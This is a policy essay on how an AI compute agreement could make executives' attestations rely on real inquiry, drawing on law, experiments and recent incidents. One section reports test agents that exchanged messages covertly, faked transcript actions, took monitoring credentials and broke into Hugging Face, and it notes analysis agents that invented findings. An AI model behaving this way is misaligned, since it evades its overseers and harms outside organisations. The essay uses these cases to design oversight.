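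The "or" lets the signer ask a single manager and never speak to the people who took the samples. The rule also doesn't specify what the signer must ask or require the question to be in writing. Under similar wording, the compute chief could ask the engineer who runs the job scheduler, "Is the report right?", and sign once the engineer nods.

Related permit rules are more specific. Under the eCFR's *Monitoring* section, a regulator may accept a signed statement in place of measurements of certain toxic chemicals. In a parallel rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Monitoring requirements* (2026), the signer asks whoever manages compliance with the limit on these chemicals, then certifies, to the best of their knowledge and belief, that "no dumping of concentrated toxic organics" into the wastewater has occurred since the last report. This closely resembles certifying that no undeclared AI run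 took place. But if the person asked lies, the regulator may have no measurements to expose the lie. The verifier of an AI agreement should therefore not accept an attestation in place of technical checks it could make.

In another wastewater certification, published on eCode360, the signer states that the facility never discharged more than 100 gallons of a category of wastewater on any day, and then fills in a blank describing the information behind the certification. The blank is worth copying because a signer who had only asked the plant manager would have to write that down, which would show how little they had checked.

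Section 418 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 (*Contents of directors' report*) requires the report to state that, so far as each director is aware, the company's auditor has all the information needed for the audit. The report must also state that each director has taken "all the steps that he ought to have taken" to find that information and make sure the auditor has it. The knowledge qualifier applies only to the first statement, so a director who never asked anybody could truthfully make that one but would have trouble making the second.

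A director must ask fellow directors and the auditors, and take any other steps required by the duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence. That general duty can cover situations no drafter foresaw, but it brings back the argument over what is reasonable. The named inquiries also leave out employees, the people most likely to know about a hidden training run. The penalty is a more useful model. A director who knows the statement is false, or is reckless about whether it is, faces up to two years in prison for failing to take reasonable steps to stop the report's approval.

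### Experiments on chosen ignorance

Signers might not ask enough questions if the agreement left it to them. Experiments suggest that many people avoid even free information if it might oblige them to give something up. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes the classic game, in which players choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. A stranger receives $1 or $5 depending on the choice, but players do not know which option is better for the stranger unless they click a button. In the original 2007 experiment, 44% of players chose without clicking.

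*Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, covered 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in this kind of experiment. Of these participants, 40% avoided easily obtainable information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. The rate of ignorance depends heavily on the setting. Grossman and Hua found rates from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies of the classic game.

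In *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance* (2022), Serra-Garcia and Szech tested whether money changes this. Their 1,559 participants came from an online labor platform and a German university. In the main version, each player had an envelope with a 50% chance of containing a $10 donation to a malaria charity. The player could take $2.50 instead of the envelope, choose the envelope, or open it before deciding. Serra-Garcia and Szech varied the price of opening it from a $2 charge to a $2 reward.

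When opening the envelope was free, only 31% of the online players in the first experiment looked inside. When it cost 10 cents, 18% did, and when it paid 10 cents, 55% did. At the university, the same change raised the share from 47% to 80%. Small incentives therefore had a large effect on how many people looked, but they mostly drew in less generous people. Among online players who opened a full envelope, 87% of those who had paid 10 cents gave up the $2.50 so that the charity got its $10, compared with 51% of those who had received 10 cents. Multiplying these figures gives the share of players with a full envelope who opened it and donated, which rose only from about 16% to 28%.

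About half of the players who received 10 cents to look, and found a donation, kept the money. Signers who are required to inquire may likewise learn of a violation and lie about it. In the pessimistic version of the earlier invented example, half of the signers who learned of a violation lied.

Moral messages had less effect than money. Serra-Garcia and Szech told some players that more than 70% of people thought it appropriate to look, or inappropriate to take the $2.50 without looking. When looking was free, 50% and 48% of these players looked, respectively, compared with 44% of those who saw no message, and the difference was not statistically significant. Vu, in *Combatting Willful Ignorance*, suggests that moralizing may even encourage avoidance by threatening people's self-image. A paragraph condemning ignorance would probably not make the compute chief ask more questions.

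Changing the default looks more promising. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman that Serra-Garcia and Szech cite, 25% of players stayed ignorant when they had to make an active choice, but only 3% did when receiving the information was the default. The agreement could have the company's compliance office send the questions on a fixed date and forward every answer to the compute chief, who would then have to do something conspicuous to stay ignorant.

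These players risked a few dollars and broke no rule by not looking, whereas the compute chief might lose a bonus, a job or their freedom. They could also get an accurate answer with one click, while the chief depends on 60 people who may lie. Grossman and Hua point out that inattention or poor reasoning may explain much of the ignorance in these games. There is some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Deliberate Ignorance and Moral Behavior* reports that avoiding information about intensive farming led people to eat more meat in university canteens as well as in an experiment. Those who avoided the information responded strongly when they received it, but the effect vanished after two weeks.

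Defaults and incentives would probably also affect executives, but not by the same number of percentage points. Ten cents was 4% of the $2.50 at stake for a player. The penalty for not asking would have to be large relative to what the compute chief could gain from an undeclared run.

### What to ask the team leads

The compute chief might email each of the 60 team leads to ask, "Are you aware of any compliance issues on your team this quarter?" A lead who launched a large run in August could answer "no" in good faith because they assumed someone else had declared it or didn't know where the threshold was. A dishonest lead could also answer "no" and later claim to have misunderstood. Even if every lead answered "no", the chief still wouldn't know whether all large runs had been declared.

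A better question asks for facts that every lead has:

> List every training run above 10^21 FLOP that your team worked on between July 1 and September 30, on any chips, including rented or borrowed ones. Include runs that automated systems started for your team. Give each run's job number, total FLOP and declaration number, if it has one. If several jobs produced or altered the same model, also give their combined FLOP. If you have no runs to list, give the job number and total FLOP of your largest training run in that period, or state that your team did no training.

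The reporting floor is a tenth of the agreement's 10^22 threshold. Sixteen H100s would reach it in about 17 hours, so few teams could answer with a bare "no". The combined total makes it harder to hide a large run by splitting it. A lead who wanted to conceal the August run would have to leave it out of a specific list or falsify its size, and the chief could check either answer against the job logs. Honest leads would need perhaps an hour each to answer, or 60 hours a quarter across the company.

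### Deadlines, silence and refusal to sign

The signer should put the question directly to all 60 team leads and to anyone else who can start or approve a run above the threshold. In the earlier example, a worry had to pass through four conversations, each with a 70% chance of passing it on, so it reached the compute chief only 24% of the time. A direct question needs only one honest answer, so at the same rate the chief would hear of the worry 70% of the time. Leads who leave during the quarter should answer before they go.

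For the quarter ending September 30, the questions could go out on October 1, with answers due by October 8. The chief would then have until October 20 to follow up and sign. Grossman and Hua report that time pressure increases willful ignorance, so the answers should not arrive on the morning of the signature.

Silence must not count as "no". If it did, a lead with something to hide could ignore the email instead of lying. Suppose one lead is hiding a run and has a 50% chance of not replying, while 4% of honest leads don't reply. With these invented numbers, each silent lead has about a 17% chance of being the one with the hidden run, compared with 1.7% for a lead picked at random. The chief should therefore send a reminder, ask the lead's manager and check the team's jobs. Anyone who still hasn't answered by October 20 goes on the list of exceptions.

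Some answers also need a follow-up, for example when a lead omits a job number, contradicts a colleague or reports a run of 9.8 × 10^21 FLOP, suspiciously close to the threshold. The chief should ask for an explanation and confirm it with a second source, because a lead who lied in the first answer could also lie in the explanation.

If problems remain, the compute chief can usually sign an attestation with exceptions, unless the exceptions are so extensive that a signature would mislead. If 20 of the 60 leads never answered, the chief has no basis for saying that no undeclared run took place. The chief should also refuse if a superior blocked the questions or insisted on removing an exception. Under FATCA, an officer who is "unable to complete" the certification puts the bank in default. An AI agreement should instead require the signer to explain the refusal by the normal deadline, and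 treat the explanation as a reason to investigate. An automatic default would give the company a reason to press a doubtful signer to sign.

### Could the list become the most anyone does?

A company's lawyers will probably advise the compute chief to ask only what the agreement requires, since any extra question could produce an answer that later looks bad. FATCA's definition encourages this, because an officer who has reviewed the procedures and obtained the written responses can plausibly claim to have finished the inquiry, even if one response was odd. A violator can also read the list of required inquiries and plan around it.

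The usual reply is to require further inquiry whenever a warning sign appears. This works well for the director's remark about a big weekend job, because the compute chief must still find out which job the director meant, even after asking all 60 leads. It does not help with a team lead who lies convincingly and leaves no sign. The requirement would also do little on its own, because a chief who avoided people and paperwork might never encounter a warning sign. The American export rules have that gap. The fixed questions help to close it because the chief receives 60 answers, some of which may contain warning signs.

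The chief can pursue only so many follow-ups each quarter. If 5% of answers trigger one, the chief has three to pursue, which is manageable. If half do, the chief has 30 and will soon treat them as a formality. The agreement should therefore name a few fairly unusual signs that require a follow-up, and add a general duty to pursue any other specific indication of an undeclared run. The general duty would bring back some argument about what is reasonable, but the argument would be about a single known fact instead of the whole inquiry.

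The verifier could make it harder to plan around the questions by adding a new one each quarter, after the quarter has ended. A team that had prepared for the standard question might not have prepared for "Which of your jobs did you restart under a new name?" Even if signers did no more than the list required, 60 specific written questions would still be considerably better than three emails to directors.

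### Draft wording for the inquiry

The inquiry clause could read as follows, with the team leads' question in an annex. Other clauses would specify which records to open, how long to keep the answers, and what protection signers get if they complete every step.

> On the first day after each quarter, the signer must send the question in the annex, in writing, to every team lead and to everyone else who could start or approve a training run above 10^22 FLOP during the quarter. The verifier may add one question. Each recipient must answer in writing within seven days. The signer must not treat silence as a "no". If a recipient does not answer, the signer must send a reminder, ask the recipient's manager and check the team's jobs. The signer must list anyone who has still not answered by the signing date. The signer must also look into every warning sign they know of, whether or not it came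 from an answer. Warning signs include an incomplete or contradictory answer, a run within 10% of the threshold, related runs that together exceed the threshold, and any other specific indication of an undeclared run. The signer must obtain an explanation and confirm it with a second source, or list the sign as unexplained. Sending the question and following up on missing answers does not excuse a failure to look into warning signs. The signer must refuse to sign if (a) they believe that an undeclared run took place and the statement does not list it, (b) a tenth or more of the recipients have not answered, or (c) anyone prevented them from making a required inquiry or listing an exception. A signer who refuses must send the verifier the reasons by the date on which the attestation was due. The attestation must state how many people the signer asked, how many answered and how many answers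 the signer followed up.

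## Records and people the signer must consult

A questionnaire is only as reliable as the people who answer it. If the team lead who launched the August run reports a smaller job instead, nothing in the 60 answers will alert the compute chief. But the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to the chips, has probably recorded the run. An agreement can name records like this one and treat the signer as knowing what they show, whether or not the signer read them.

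### Deemed knowledge of a record

When an attestation names a record the signer must consult, the verifier can check that record instead of guessing what a team lead would have said if asked. For example, the verifier can see whether the August log lists a particular training run. If it does, a compute chief who signed without reading the log can't use ignorance as an excuse.

What a record "shows" is less obvious. A large developer's scheduler might log several hundred thousand jobs a quarter. If a team split one run into 30 jobs, a reader could find the run only by adding up those 30 lines, and in hindsight people will think the chief should have done so. The agreement should therefore name a search for each record. The scheduler log could be searched for every model whose training jobs together used more than 10^21 FLOP. If that search returned 200 lines, the chief could read them in an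 afternoon and would count as knowing only those lines.

Under the draft wording, the heaviest penalty is for signing a statement the signer knows is incorrect, which would be unjust for a chief who overlooked line 143. It seems fairer to treat the chief as having noticed the line, which would put the oversight in the middle category, along with ignoring the director's remark about a big weekend job. If somebody falsified the log and the chief had no sign of it, the chief should not be liable.

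### Matching violations to records and people

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about three kinds of violation: false declarations, undeclared use of known clusters, and undeclared chips. Each list includes people who tamper with monitoring equipment. The table below has a separate row for tampering, adds violations by AI agents, and lists suggested records for each kind of violation.

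| Violation | People likely to know | Records to search |
|---|---|---|
| A developer misdescribes a declared run | Researchers and engineers on the run; executives and managers who ordered the false declaration | Training-run register, scheduler log, code and data versions, evaluation results |
| A team carries out an undeclared run on a known cluster | Engineers on the run, or on a permitted job that hides it; cluster managers | Scheduler log, power readings, cloud bills, evaluation results |
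| The developer hides chips or a data center | Construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers; finance, procurement and legal staff | Chip inventory, purchase orders, power and cloud bills |
| Someone tampers with the verifier's equipment | Engineers who designed the workaround; data-center technicians | Maintenance tickets, camera footage, hardware and software change logs |
| AI agents break a rule on their own | Possibly nobody; sometimes on-call security staff | Security alerts, network logs, incident reports, agent transcripts |

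Internal complaints could be relevant to any row. Evaluation results can reveal undeclared training runs. If the developer tested a model that matches no declared run, the results show that someone trained it in an undeclared one.

Bills and power readings reveal only large violations. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 2,700 H100-hours. Renting the chips at $3 an hour would add about $8,000 to a cloud bill, which nobody at a large developer would notice. In a 100-megawatt data center, the run would use less than a thousandth of a day's electricity. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $800,000 and be harder to miss. For small runs, the chief has to rely mainly on the scheduler log.

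The engineer who runs the scheduler may be able to edit that log or start jobs outside it. The chief should compare it with a record that somebody else keeps, such as the cloud provider's list of rented machines. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest checking whether a company's cash flows add up. They note that a violator could forge the documents, but that forgery is harder when employees can report it.

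### Records to fetch and information to deliver

The agreement has to require other people to give signers information they would not know to ask about, such as a complaint they have never heard of or a security alert that a colleague closed. The compute chief can fetch a log without such a requirement because the chief knows the log exists.

The people a signer must consult will often be reluctant to report problems. Halabi (2016), in *Collective Corporate Knowledge and the Federal False Claims Act*, reviews research on why bad news moves up a company more slowly than good news, if it moves up at all. Employees who fear dismissal have good reason to soften or conceal a problem. Managers can also discourage reports without meaning to. At Ford, the manager in charge of the Pinto judged design decisions by whether the car stayed under 2,000 pounds and sold for around $2,000. His subordinates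 learned to apply that rule themselves and stopped referring decisions to him. At least 27 people died between 1973 and 1980 because of a flaw in the car's fuel tank, and it is still hard to say what Ford as a company knew about it.

One answer is to pool employees' knowledge. Halabi quotes an American trial judge who told jurors to treat that knowledge "as if it was added together and combined into one collective pool of information". Federal courts disagree about whether the False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for government money, allows this. Halabi thinks it should, with a defense for companies that can show they were merely negligent or mistaken.

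Pooling knowledge makes sense for the developer's liability, since the developer can decide how information moves. It would be unfair to the compute chief, who would be liable for a fact known only to a technician in another country. A delivery duty is narrower because it specifies which posts must report, what and how quickly, and penalizes the person who withholds the information instead of the signer who never received it.

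### The designated person in shipping

The International Safety Management Code, which became compulsory for nearly all seagoing merchant ships by 2002, requires each shipping company to appoint a "designated person" ashore. Under section 4, as quoted by AFCAN (2018), this person monitors safety and pollution prevention and has "direct access to the highest level of management". The Australian Maritime Safety Authority adds that crew at all levels should be able to contact the designated person. According to ITIC, a maritime insurer, the code was meant to stop senior managers from claiming that they had left everything to a superintendent and knew nothing of what happened aboard.

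Ignorance can save a shipowner a lot of money. Under an American law of 1851, an owner may limit liability for many accidents to the value of the ship and its pending freight charges by proving that the fault occurred without the owner's "privity or knowledge". Allen (2000), in *Limitation of Liability*, cites a count of 166 such cases decided between 1953 and 1996, in which owners won the limit 63 times.

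Courts have gradually made ignorance harder to plead. In 1923, a federal appeals court held that only actual knowledge counted. By 1984, another had treated an owner as knowing whatever "could have been discovered through reasonable diligence". The outcome can also depend on whose knowledge the law counts. For deaths and injuries on seagoing ships, but not for cargo losses, the statute treats the owner as knowing what the ship's master knew before the voyage began. In a 1959 case, the master knew that the ship was unseaworthy, and the court refused to limit the owner's liability to the families of dead sailors but limited it for the cargo owners' claims.

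Some lawyers expected the designated person to end the American limit for ships under the code, because somebody so well informed would always know. Because the code requires access to management, not management authority, Allen thought a court would not automatically treat the designated person's knowledge as the company's. Under general agency principles, the company would be charged with what that person actually knew, after a reasonable time to pass it on, but not with what that person should have known. Allen also worried that a broad reading would penalize the owners who took the code most seriously, since their designated persons would know the most.

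The post can be uncomfortable to hold. Anderson, in *Keystone or scapegoat?*, still saw many gray areas in the role more than seven years after the first compliance deadline. Sollien, Jensen and Schøyen (2014), in *Designated Person Ashore*, investigated how legally exposed its holders are after an accident.

An AI agreement could settle in advance what Allen had to predict. The developer would appoint a designated person whom any engineer could contact and who could see the compute chief without a manager's permission. Two working days after the designated person learned something, the chief would be treated as having noticed it, even if the chief had avoided meeting them. The designated person would be responsible for passing information on, but not for the violation. A violator would still try to keep the designated person uninformed, so this post cannot replace the searches.

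### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents, each in its own isolated environment, and nobody told them to attack a real company. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercises were scored.

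The agents' message board was inside Artifactory, a server they were supposed to use for downloading software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signs. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using such a board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Responders traced a June 27 security alert to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the server had crashed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or grasp its significance. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

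Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the May observation and the June alert as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In law, they might count as facts that employees knew and leaders did not. If an agreement had required a senior person to attest that no agent reached the internet without permission between April and June, the attestation would have been wrong. A duty to give the signer the observation and the alert, which probably filled a few pages, would have been enough to reveal the error.

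A signer could not realistically have read everything the agents wrote. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. If the average were 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, one transcript would take about 100 hours to read and all of them about 65 working years. OpenAI had also picked most of these transcripts by searching for the name of the message board, which a signer in June would not have known to look for. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from cep, points out that the first usable signs came from monitoring the infrastructure, not from the agents' recorded reasoning.

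The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had faked some actions, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, and none showed when individual actions took place. By July 19, agents had obtained credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Any list of records should therefore include at least one log that the agents cannot write to or delete.

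OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though that is easier to claim in hindsight. Staff who receive a serious alert must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A signer would find a list of these alerts and how staff resolved each one far more useful than the transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR has also urged companies to log these incidents systematically.

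Anthropic had a comparable problem. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and in July it reported three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A signer at Anthropic who asked every employee in April about intrusions during the first quarter could have been told, honestly but wrongly, that there were none.

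### Facts that only AI agents hold

The same thing could happen with a training run. Suppose a research agent working for one of the 60 teams trains the same model in 30 separate jobs overnight, each using 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Together the jobs use 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The team lead sees a better model in the morning and never learns how the agent made it.

Existing legal doctrines probably would not treat the developer as knowing about this run. Pooling employees' knowledge doesn't help, because no employee knows about it. Agency law can attribute a human agent's knowledge to a company, but courts developed that rule for people, and applying it to software would invite years of litigation. Courts would also have to decide what an AI agent "knew" after its memory is gone. In the OpenAI incident, resets sometimes erased an agent's recent history.

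An agreement can avoid the question of who knew about a run by treating signers as knowing what the records show. If a run is split into 30 jobs, the scheduler log contains all of them, whoever or whatever started them. A search that totals jobs by model would find the run, so the compute chief counts as having noticed it.

The agreement could also require AI agents to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might have to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove that training, but those who did would become potential witnesses. In the OpenAI incident, however, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, although agents recognized that it was outside their task. Reports from agents would be a useful additional source, but a signer should not treat the absence of reports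 as evidence of compliance.

### Who answers for an AI summary?

Signers will ask AI systems to read records they cannot read themselves. Anthropic first filtered its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

METR's experience with analysis agents suggests caution. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work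 by hand in the time available.

If the compute chief were presumed to know everything in the underlying records, a single omission in a summary could make an honest chief liable, and few people would sign. But presuming that the chief knows only the summary would let a developer choose a summarizing system that tends to leave out bad news, giving signers a new way to stay deliberately ignorant. A compromise is to make the developer responsible for every omission and for correcting the attestation, and the chief responsible only for using a system that the company had properly tested.

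One such test is to plant invented violations in the records. If testers plant 20, a system that misses 10% of violations has only about a 12% chance of finding them all (0.9^20), so the test would usually expose it. However, the test measures only how well the system finds the kinds of violations the testers thought of. The system should also be a different model from the one whose work it reviews, and a person should read a random sample of what it dismissed.

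### Closed and open lists

With a closed list, the compute chief knows when the work is done. But a violator can move a run to an unlisted system, and systems change. Few drafters would have thought to list Artifactory, a server for downloading software packages, and by the time anybody added it, OpenAI had removed it from that research environment. A list should therefore describe records by function, such as "any log of jobs run on AI chips", rather than by product name.

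An open list, such as "all relevant records", never goes out of date, but the chief can't tell when they have consulted enough. At Anthropic, it could have meant consulting 481 million transcripts. The verifier could also argue that almost any confidential file was relevant and ask to see it. With a closed list of searches, the chief can read the results while the records stay inside the company, and disputes are limited to a few known files.

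Publishing the whole list would help violators plan. Baker and colleagues discuss the same dilemma for technical checks and suggest states might publish some details and keep others confidential. The verifier could similarly publish the standard searches and add one each quarter, as with the questions to team leads. Deemed knowledge would apply only to these searches, and the general duty to look into warning signs would cover everything else.

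### Draft list for the compute chief

> Before signing, the signer must obtain the results of six searches covering the whole quarter: (1) the job logs of all AI chips the developer owned or rented, for every model whose training jobs together used more than 10^21 FLOP, whoever or whatever started them; (2) the training-run register, for every run above 10^22 FLOP from search 1 that has no declaration number; (3) the chip inventory and purchase records, for every AI chip the developer bought, sold, moved or could not locate; (4) power and cloud bills, for every site or rented machine missing from the job logs; (5) evaluation results, for every model that does not appear in search 1 or an earlier declaration; and (6) the security incident register, for every alert involving a training cluster or an AI agent, with the reason for closing it. The verifier may add one search after the quarter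 ends. The heads of security, cluster operations, procurement and legal affairs, and whoever receives internal complaints, must report any specific sign of an undeclared run to the designated person within two working days, leaving out complainants' names. The designated person must inform the signer within two further working days. Anyone who withholds a report commits an offense. The signer counts as having noticed everything that these searches returned or would have returned, and everything the designated person learned at least two working days before the signature. This does not apply to information that somebody falsified or concealed, unless the signer had a sign of it. An AI system may carry out or summarize the searches if the developer has tested it on planted violations, it is not a model whose activity it reviews, and a person has checked a random sample of what it left out.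 The developer is responsible for the system's omissions. A signer who relies on a system without confirming that it meets these conditions has skipped a required inquiry.

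## Certifying that a rule was kept or that a process was followed

The compute chief's draft statement contains two kinds of claim. "No training run above 10^22 FLOP took place", apart from declared and listed runs, is an outcome attestation, a statement that the developer kept a rule. "I made every inquiry that the agreement requires" is a process attestation, a statement that specified controls exist, or that someone followed or tested them. A developer's lawyers will usually prefer the process attestation, because the company can make it true by its own efforts.

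### The two claims compared with what happened

Suppose the compute chief signed the two claims separately.

| What happened | "No undeclared run took place" | "I questioned all 60 team leads and ran the six searches" |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared run | True, even if the chief checked nothing | True if the chief took those steps, otherwise false |
| An undeclared run | False, even if the chief did everything right | True if the chief took those steps, otherwise false |

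If the team lead in charge of the August run lied and doctored the log, the chief could truthfully attest that the process of 60 questions and six searches was followed while the company was breaking the agreement. The outcome attestation, which says the company kept the rule, would be false, and the chief would have to correct it even after following every instruction. An outcome attestation can also be true by luck, since a chief who never looked may work for a compliant company.

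The value of a process attestation as evidence of compliance depends on how well the process prevents violations. Suppose that all 1,000 developers in the earlier invented example install a gate in the job scheduler that rejects any training job above the threshold unless the team enters a declaration number. All 1,000 signers could then truthfully attest that they have a gate. Without it, 100 of the developers would violate the agreement. If the gate stops 80 of those, 980 developers comply and 20 don't, odds of 49 to 1. If it stops only 10, the odds are about 10 to 1, barely better than the 9 to 1 without a gate.

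### Four strengths of process claim

| Claim | Applied to the gate | How an undeclared run could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | "The scheduler has a gate." | Somebody switched the gate off |
| It is reasonably designed | "The gate is reasonably designed to stop undeclared runs." | Somebody switched it off, or the design had a flaw that seemed minor |
| Staff followed it | "The gate was on at every cluster all quarter, and nobody overrode it." | The team split the run into 30 jobs, each below the threshold |
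| Somebody tested it and it worked | "Testers tried to get 40 undeclared runs past the gate, and it blocked all 40." | The team used a method that the testers had not tried |

"Reasonably designed" is an opinion, whereas the other claims describe facts that somebody could check. After a failure, the company can probably find an expert to testify that the design looked sensible at the time. This may be why some compliance officers would like to certify only the design. One claim also doesn't necessarily imply another, because staff can follow a badly designed control perfectly.

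Even a perfect result leaves some doubt, as with the planted violations used to test summarizing systems. A gate that misses 7% of attempts would block 40 in a row about one time in 20. The attestation should therefore give the number and kinds of attempts, so that the verifier can see what the testers left out.

### Where existing certifications fall on this scale

The Volcker Rule restricts American banks from trading on their own account and from investing in hedge funds and similar vehicles. The eCFR's *Compliance Program Requirement; Violations* requires the chief executive of a bank with significant trading to attest every year that the bank has "processes to establish, maintain, enforce, review, test and modify" its compliance program "in a manner reasonably designed to achieve compliance". This is weaker than the words "enforce" and "test" make it sound, because the chief executive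 vouches for having a way to test the program but not for the results. Those results should exist, since the bank must separately arrange independent tests of the program's effectiveness and keep, for at least five years, records that demonstrate compliance.

The attestation covers only the program's design, although guidance from the FDIC, an American bank regulator, mentioned giving chief executives time to review the program's "design and operation". The Fiscal Times' *Volcker Rule Lets Bank CEOs 'Off the Hook'* (2013) called the attestation a lower bar than some had predicted. It reported that chief executives would be held personally responsible for a violation only if they had deliberately misled regulators about the bank's compliance efforts.

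FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, uses similar wording and states the limits of the certification openly. Under FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*, the chief executive is "certifying only as to having processes in place". The chief executive must review a report on those processes, but the report "need not contain any conclusions" reached by following them. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, a separate FINRA rule requires an annual report to senior management with test results and significant exceptions. An AI agreement should require signers to attach results like these to the attestation itself.

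The FINRA rule does have one feature worth borrowing. If the chief compliance officer concludes that the certification lacks an adequate basis, the chief executive violates the rule by signing it. The head of a developer's internal monitoring team could have the same power over the compute chief's signature. FINRA lets one person hold both jobs, which removes the check, so the agreement should require the monitoring head and the compute chief to be different people.

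The US Justice Department started using compliance certifications in corporate settlements in 2022. According to Nixon Peabody's *Chief compliance officer certifications* (2022), Kenneth Polite, a senior department official, had asked prosecutors to consider having chief executives and chief compliance officers certify that the company's compliance program was reasonably designed and implemented and that it was "functioning effectively".

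The plea agreements of Glencore, a commodities company accused of bribery and market manipulation, were an early example of requiring executives to certify a compliance program. Covington's *DOJ Signals Requirement for CEOs and CCOs to Provide Compliance Program Certifications* (2022) reports that the chief executive and the chief compliance officer must both sign the certification 30 days before the agreement's term ends. Mondaq's *Belt and suspenders* lists three statements in the certification: that the officers know the company's compliance obligations, that the program meets the agreement's requirements, and that it is "reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations". The list does not include a statement that the program is "functioning effectively". A knowing and willful misstatement in the certification is a federal crime.

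Prosecutors did not have to rely on those signatures alone, because Glencore also had to accept an independent monitor for three years. The department was considering a stronger certification for companies that report on themselves without a monitor. Reed Smith's *DOJ's certification policy seeks to empower chief compliance officers* (2022) describes it as certifying that every compliance report during the settlement is "true, accurate, and complete". An AI agreement could likewise demand more from signers at sites that inspectors cannot visit.

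Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code requires the strongest kind of declaration, but only about one day a year. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC)'s *Provision 29 Mythbuster* explains that a company's board must declare whether its material controls were effective on the balance sheet date and describe any that were not. Companies generally seem to have identified between 30 and 50 such controls. Companies don't have to list the controls, describe the tests or hire an outside reviewer, and the FRC supplies no wording for the declaration. The first declarations are due in 2027.

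The single date would be a serious flaw in an AI agreement. Boards need not report a failure that the company fixed before the balance sheet date, unless it became public. If somebody switched off the compute chief's gate for one August weekend and it was working again by September 30, the declaration would be true. A process attestation therefore has to cover every day of the quarter. Boards also don't have to revise the declaration if a problem is discovered later, and the declaration comes from the board as a whole instead of a named signer.

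Provision 29 closes one loophole, which let companies tell shareholders that they had reviewed their controls without telling them the result. In a 2023 review of 100 companies' reports, described in the FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024*, 84 companies said they had reviewed their controls' effectiveness, but only 69 reported on that effectiveness, so at least 15 left out the result.

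### When process duties change results

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied rules that require companies to plan their own ways of reducing a risk. Food producers, for example, must identify where contamination could occur and monitor those points. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach makes most sense when companies differ too much for one prescribed method and the regulator cannot easily measure the outcome. California's frontier AI law takes a similar approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trusting developers to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify their claims.

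Later tests give some support to process duties. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants and found that toxic releases fell more at plants that had to plan how to prevent pollution than at other plants. But the plants reported their own releases, and Bennear later warned that part of an apparent decline in such data can come from plants falling below the reporting threshold. AI teams could similarly keep runs just under 10^22 FLOP.

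King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that American chemical companies in the Responsible Care program improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Members had promised to follow codes of good management but faced no real penalty for ignoring them.

Whether anybody checks seems to matter. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had committed to policing their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep that commitment if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions, which suggests that threats can lead facilities to make commitments they don't keep.

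The comparison with AI has limits, because a factory often saves money by wasting fewer chemicals, while a developer that wants a secret run benefits from bypassing its own internal checks. Process duties would probably prevent many runs by team leads who had forgotten the threshold, but far fewer by executives who had decided to cheat.

### OpenAI's reviews between training and release

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release, on November 18, 2026. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes three stages. Models first train and run in isolated environments, then staff use them for real work, and finally the public gets access. Before each move, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards.

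Some of these safeguards could support the strongest kind of process claim. OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out. A signer could attest to how many attempts were made and how many succeeded. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that is connected to every research job in which a model generates output and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A signer could have testers stop 20 randomly chosen jobs each quarter and report the slowest time.

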